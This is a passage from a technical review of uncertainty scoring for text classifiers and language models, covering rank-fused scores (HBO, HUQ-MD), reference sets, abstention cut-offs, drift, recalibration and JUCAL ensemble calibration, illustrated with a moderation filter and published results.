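Here $r_{\text{probe}}$ and $r_{\text{prob}}$ are the answer's normalised ranks on the two uncertainty scores. Suppose an answer ranks 0.9 on the probe's score, which indicates high uncertainty, but only 0.3 on the other because the language model gives it a high probability. At $R = 0.1$ the weights are 0.4 for the probe rank and 0.6 for the probability rank, so the answer scores 0.54. At $R = 0.3$ it scores 0.42. From $R = 0.5$ onwards the probe has no influence, and the score stays at 0.3.

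The weight changes smoothly, so HBO has no jumps like those at HUQ's boundaries. HBO also gives the probe very little weight. If test distances follow the same distribution as training distances, the probe contributes nothing to half of the answers, and its average weight is 12.5%.

On short answers with Llama, HBO scores 0.66 without a shift, higher than the probe (0.63) and the answer's probability (0.57). It scores 0.61 under the mild shift and 0.57, the same as the answer's probability, under all three larger shifts. Most answers under the larger shifts presumably lie beyond the median training distance, where HBO returns the probability's rank. With Gemma, HBO is slightly ahead of the probability without a shift (0.67 against 0.64), slightly behind it under the mild shift (0.61), and level with it under the larger ones.

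HBO is therefore much more robust than HUQ on short answers, but mainly because it stops using the probe early enough. Stacey and colleagues tried only one other version, in which the weight on the probability is $R$ itself. They chose between the two using SciQ, one of the three test datasets. Without SciQ, HBO's lead over the probability under the mild shift shrinks from 0.04 to 0.02.

HBO works poorly on long answers, such as summaries. It falls back on the answer's probability, which is no better than chance at indicating the quality of a long answer, scoring −0.01 with Llama and −0.10 with Gemma. Even without a shift, HBO lowers the probe's score from 0.32 to 0.20 with Llama and to 0.03 with Gemma. Under the shifts, HBO never scores above 0.03 with either model, and the probe's best score is only 0.12. Stacey and colleagues designed HBO for short answers and leave long ones to future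 work.

Backing off to a second signal makes sense only if that signal is more reliable than the first on texts unlike the training data. A language model's output probability comes from training on an enormous range of text, while the probe was trained on 1,800 examples. A toxicity classifier has no such independent signal, because its SR comes from a layer trained on the same limited set of posts. This makes SR more like the probe than like the language model's probability.

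HBO also never treats a large distance as a warning by itself. If it were applied to a classifier, with SR in place of the output probability, it would score the most unfamiliar posts by SR alone. In the earlier example, the new slang post had the highest MD of the six posts but the second-lowest SR, so a filter using this rule would accept its prediction as one of the safest. On ParaDetox, where MD finds errors far better than SR, the rule would discard the more useful score.

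## Reference sets, abstention thresholds and calibration

A text's rank depends on the reference set, so anyone deploying a fused score has to decide which texts go into that set. Vazhentsev and colleagues write only that they rank texts in "some dataset D". Their table of example texts gives the share of test texts with a lower score, so they used the test set at least there. Vazhentsev and Khamadeev mention ranking across "the entire dataset" without saying which one. The 2025 medical study fitted its hybrid scores on validation data. A moderation team could use the training texts, the current batch of new posts, or held-out texts.

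### Training texts make new texts look unfamiliar

Training texts are readily available, but they lie closer to their class centres than new texts do, because the centres and the covariance matrix come from those same texts. Their Mahalanobis distance (MD) averages exactly $d$, the number of features. If the features are Gaussian, new texts from the same source have a higher average, measured from their own class centre:

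$$\mathbb{E}[\text{MD of a new text}] \approx d\,\frac{n}{n-d},$$

where $n$ is the number of training texts. The table applies this to 768 features and the training sets from the 2023 experiments.

| Dataset | Training texts | Average MD, training texts | Average MD, new texts | Training texts with a lower MD than an average new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 20,740 | 768 | 798 | 78% |
| ToxiGen | 9,000 | 768 | 840 | 97% |
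| ImplicitHate | 2,150 | 768 | 1,195 | almost 100% |

On ToxiGen, the middle 80% of new texts would have density ranks between about 0.65 and 1, instead of between 0.1 and 0.9. Softmax ranks can be distorted too, because a network that has nearly memorised its training texts gives most of them a softmax response (SR) close to 0, so new texts tend to rank high. The balance between the two scores then depends on which set of ranks is more distorted, and α no longer describes it.

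HUQ's thresholds are percentiles of the training scores, so the same bias could affect them. By the Gaussian estimate, a $\delta_{\min}$ that covers 10% of ToxiGen's training texts would cover only about 0.4% of new texts, leaving the in-distribution region almost empty. In one published Jigsaw example, however, $\delta_{\min}$ was 20%, and a comment with a higher MD than 16% of the test set still counted as in-distribution. The Gaussian estimate would put only about 5% of new texts below that threshold, so either the bias is smaller with real features than with Gaussian ones, or the threshold came from texts outside the training set.

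Held-out texts avoid both distortions, provided that the final network never trains on them. In the 2023 experiments it did.

### Ranking within a batch

Ranking new posts against each other needs no stored data, but it makes each post's treatment depend on the other posts in its batch. Suppose posts are ranked from least to most uncertain, and a post with an SR of 0.30 arrives with nine routine replies whose SRs lie between 0.01 and 0.12. It ranks last of the ten. In a harder batch, where two of the other posts have SRs of 0.22 and 0.27 and seven have SRs between 0.33 and 0.49, the same post ranks third.

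A filter that defers one post in ten would send this post to a moderator if it were in the easy batch but accept its label automatically if it were in the hard batch, even though the classifier's probabilities for the post are the same in both.

With a fused score, the order of two posts can depend on the other posts. Suppose post A has an SR of 0.30 and an MD of 800, and post B has an SR of 0.20 and an MD of 900. If five other posts have SRs between 0.20 and 0.30 and none has an MD between 800 and 900, A ranks six places above B on SR and B ranks one place above A on MD. At α = 0.5, A gets the higher uncertainty score. If the five posts instead fall between A and B on MD and none does on SR, B gets the higher score. The Borda count in voting also adds up ranks, so a third candidate can change the order of two others.

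A group could exploit this on a public site by flooding it with borderline posts, which would push other doubtful posts down the ranking and past the moderators.

Batch ranking guarantees the review workload as a share of each batch, because the system defers a fixed fraction, such as the top tenth. This suits a hospital that processes a day's records overnight and has staff to read a fixed number of them. It is less suitable for a discussion site, which has to decide about each post as it arrives.

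### Scoring one text at a time

With stored held-out scores, a filter can score each post separately.

1. Run the trained classifier on $N$ held-out texts and record the SR and MD of each.
2. Sort the SRs into one list and the MDs into another, and store both.
3. Use these lists to compute the fused score of every held-out text, and store the cut-off that 10% of them exceed.
4. For a new post, compute SR and MD, count how many stored values are no higher than each, and divide both counts by $N$.
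5. Combine the two shares using α, and defer the post if the result is above the cut-off.

Binary search makes step 4 fast. With 10,000 held-out texts, it takes about 14 comparisons per list, and the two lists take up about 160 kilobytes. The full HUQ rule needs a third list containing the SRs of the in-distribution held-out texts, while HUQ-2 uses the same two lists as the plain average.

None of these steps requires labels, although tuning α does. A post's score now depends only on the post, the classifier and the stored lists, so the team can reproduce it if a user disputes a decision a month later.

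### Setting the cut-off and watching it drift

With 1,000 held-out texts and no ties, the cut-off for 10% abstention is the 900th-lowest fused score. This score is 0.9 if SR and MD put every text in the same order, but it is usually different. For example, if the two ranks are independent and α is 0.5, the cut-off is 0.776, and using 0.9 instead would defer only 2% of texts. A team therefore needs to recompute the cut-off whenever α, the density score or the classifier changes.

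The size of the held-out set limits how closely the cut-off can match the target abstention rate. For a target of 10%, the true rate is typically off by about two percentage points with 200 held-out texts and by about one with 1,000.

A larger error comes from changes in the posts. Suppose new slang spreads until it appears in 20% of posts. The MDs of these posts exceed everything in the reference set, so their density ranks are 1, while their softmax ranks remain evenly spread. At α = 0.5, a slang post's combined score exceeds the cut-off of 0.776 if its softmax rank is above 0.553, so the filter defers about 45% of slang posts. It still defers 10% of the other posts. Out of 1,000 posts a day, it now defers about 169, which is more than the 100 the moderators have time for.

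A jump like this is a useful warning, since chance alone would rarely move the daily count by more than about 20. But a steady rate does not prove that nothing has changed. If the classifier is confident about the slang and all the softmax ranks are below 0.55, the filter defers none of those posts, and the rate falls to 8% even if many of the confident labels are wrong.

The team can restore the 10% rate by recomputing the cut-off from last week's fused scores, again without labels. This controls the workload but not the error rate among accepted posts. Leaving the two reference lists unchanged is safer. If the team replaced them with recent posts, the slang posts' density ranks would spread out between 0.8 and 1, and slang would look more familiar even though the classifier had learned nothing about it.

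### Abstention in new domains and languages

Khallaf and Sharoff measured the effect of abstaining at fixed rates, both on data like the training data and on shifted data. They fine-tuned multilingual BERT to label texts as simple or complex. The training data came from ReadMe++, a collection graded by difficulty for language learners. Texts at level B1 or below counted as simple, and those at C1 or C2 as complex. The roughly 6,200 examples were in Arabic, English, French, Hindi and Russian.

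The shifted tests used two sources. One contrasted Wikipedia with Vikidia, a children's encyclopaedia, in Catalan, English, French, Italian and Spanish. The other contained 334 original and simplified Spanish news texts. Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, was 0.83 in cross-validation on ReadMe++, 0.68 on the encyclopaedias and 0.67 on the news.

Their HUQ-MD is the plain rank average without regions, and it ranks examples within the dataset under test. They do not report the value of α.

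On ReadMe++, abstaining on 10% of the texts raised macro F1 by an average of 3.2 percentage points with HUQ-MD and 3.1 with either MD or SR. The gains typically varied by a point or more between cross-validation folds, so no method was clearly best. A much better overall ranking made little difference at this abstention rate. In French, HUQ-MD ranked a random error as more uncertain than a random correct prediction 76% of the time, compared with 64% for SR, but the gains in macro F1 were 3.2 and 3.0 points.

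The next table shows the gains on shifted data when the classifier abstained on 15% of texts. "Dropout" is SR computed from the average of 20 Monte Carlo dropout passes.

| Test texts | SR | MD | HUQ-MD | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan encyclopaedias | −0.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| English encyclopaedias | 2.6 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| French encyclopaedias | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Spanish encyclopaedias | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
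| Spanish news | −0.2 | −3.1 | −2.3 | 2.8 |

On all five test sets, HUQ-MD did better than the worse of its two inputs but not as well as the better one. On the Spanish news, abstaining with MD or HUQ-MD lowered macro F1, although results there varied by about eight points between folds. Dropout did best in every row of this table, but it is much slower.

Ranking within the test set may have contributed to the weak results for HUQ-MD. If every Catalan sentence is far from the training data, a rank within the Catalan set shows only which sentences are slightly further away than others. Stored ranks would have flagged the whole set as unfamiliar, but a fixed cut-off might then have deferred far more than 15% of it.

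Khallaf and Sharoff conclude that Mahalanobis distance (MD) was the most consistent score across languages and metrics. They found that softmax response (SR) was competitive on familiar data and that distance-based scores were unstable under a domain shift. In their assessment, HUQ-MD ranked errors consistently well but was much weaker in calibration.

The paper's overall comparison probably underrates HUQ-MD, because it seems to use the area under the risk-coverage curve in the wrong direction. The paper describes a lower area as better and reverses the sign before comparing methods. HUQ-MD's area in English is 0.94, which cannot be an average error rate for a classifier that is right 89% of the time. The value fits the average accuracy among kept predictions, where higher is better. Under that reading, 0.94 corresponds to a normalised area of about 0.46, and the paper reports 0.47. If this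 reading is right, the comparison penalised HUQ-MD for ranking predictions well.

### Why a rank is not a probability of error

HUQ-MD is poorly calibrated because it uses ranks. Normalised ranks average about 0.5 within their own reference set, so treating one minus the fused rank as confidence gives an average confidence of 0.5 for every classifier, whatever α is. If the classifier is right 84% of the time, it appears underconfident by 34 percentage points.

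Khallaf and Sharoff calculated confidence as one minus the normalised uncertainty. The table compares SR and HUQ-MD on three languages. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when predictions are grouped into 15 bins by confidence.

| Language | Score | Normalised area (higher is better) | Mean confidence minus accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
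| Arabic | SR | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Arabic | HUQ-MD | 0.39 | −0.33 | 0.34 |
| English | SR | 0.31 | −0.08 | 0.15 |
| English | HUQ-MD | 0.47 | −0.39 | 0.39 |
| French | SR | 0.26 | −0.05 | 0.16 |
| French | HUQ-MD | 0.63 | −0.38 | 0.38 |

The recall figures imply accuracies of about 0.83 in Arabic, 0.89 in English and 0.88 in French. Subtracting these from 0.5 gives −0.33, −0.39 and −0.38, which match the reported values for HUQ-MD. The calibration error adds almost no information, because it cannot be smaller than the size of the average gap.

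A third calibration metric, the slope of a line fitted to correctness against confidence, also penalises using ranks as confidence scores. The ideal slope is 1, but at the English accuracy, evenly spread ranks would have a slope of about 0.57 even if every error ranked below every correct prediction in confidence. HUQ-MD's slope was 0.31.

### Recalibrating the fused score

A team can estimate error probabilities from held-out texts with known labels. In this invented example, the classifier made 80 errors on 1,000 held-out posts.

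| Fused score | Posts | Errors | Estimated chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 500 | 8 | 1.6% |
| 0.5 to 0.65 | 255 | 14 | 5.5% |
| 0.65 to 0.776 | 145 | 22 | 15% |
| Above 0.776 | 100 | 36 | 36% |

A post with a fused score of 0.7 has an estimated 15% chance of being wrong. With more data, isotonic regression can replace the fixed bins. It fits the errors with the best step function that never decreases as the score rises. With few errors, a logistic curve is safer because it has only two parameters. Even in the top bin, where errors are most common, the estimated error rate of 36% has a standard error of about five percentage points.

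With probabilities, a team can set the cut-off by cost. If a wrong automatic decision costs as much as ten manual reviews, deferring a post is worthwhile when its chance of error exceeds 10%. In the example, that means a cut-off of about 0.65 and 245 deferred posts. These estimates and the cut-off become unreliable when the kinds of posts change.

Recalibration with an increasing function never reverses the order of two posts, so it cannot improve the choice of which posts to defer. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, make the same point about temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by one constant before the softmax. Applying it to an ensemble's averaged prediction did not change their measures of uncertainty ranking.

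### JUCAL: calibrating both kinds of uncertainty

JUCAL, short for Joint Uncertainty Calibration, uses two constants to calibrate an ensemble of $M$ networks. Let $f_m(x)$ be the raw outputs of network $m$ for text $x$ and $\bar f(x)$ their average over the networks. The calibrated probabilities are

$$\bar p(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \operatorname{Softmax}\left(\frac{(1-c_2)\,\bar f(x) + c_2\, f_m(x)}{c_1}\right).$$

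The constant $c_1$ is a temperature. Raising it makes every network less confident, which mainly adjusts aleatoric uncertainty. The constant $c_2$ scales the disagreement between the networks, which represents epistemic uncertainty. Heiss and colleagues choose the pair that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on held-out texts, a loss that heavily penalises confident mistakes.

For example, suppose two networks classify posts as toxic or harmless. On a familiar post, both networks' raw output for "toxic" is 1.5 higher than for "harmless", and the averaged probability of "toxic" is 0.82. On a post in new slang, the differences are 4 and 1, and the averaged probability is 0.86. The ensemble is more confident about the slang post even though its networks disagree. With $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 3$, the slang differences become 7 and −2, and the averaged probability falls to 0.56. The familiar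 post stays at 0.82, so the ensemble is now more confident about it than about the slang post.

Like the fusion weight α, JUCAL's two constants set the balance between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. JUCAL's output is already a probability, but the method needs several trained networks because it measures epistemic uncertainty by how much they disagree instead of by distance from the training texts.

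Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on six text classification tasks, each with a full training set and a 10% sample. The ensembles combined 5 or 50 fine-tuned language models. Compared with existing calibration methods, JUCAL lowered the negative log-likelihood by up to 15%. Its prediction sets also needed up to 20% fewer labels to include the correct one at a chosen rate, usually 99%. On most datasets, five models with JUCAL did better than 50 with ordinary temperature scaling.

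JUCAL's gains in ranking are harder to apply to abstention. It consistently improved a measure of how well the probabilities separate each class from the others, but a moderation team needs to separate wrong predictions from correct ones. The error rate averaged over all rejection rates is more relevant, and Heiss and colleagues report that JUCAL improved it on most datasets. They compared JUCAL with uncalibrated and temperature-scaled ensembles, not with a fused score from a single network.
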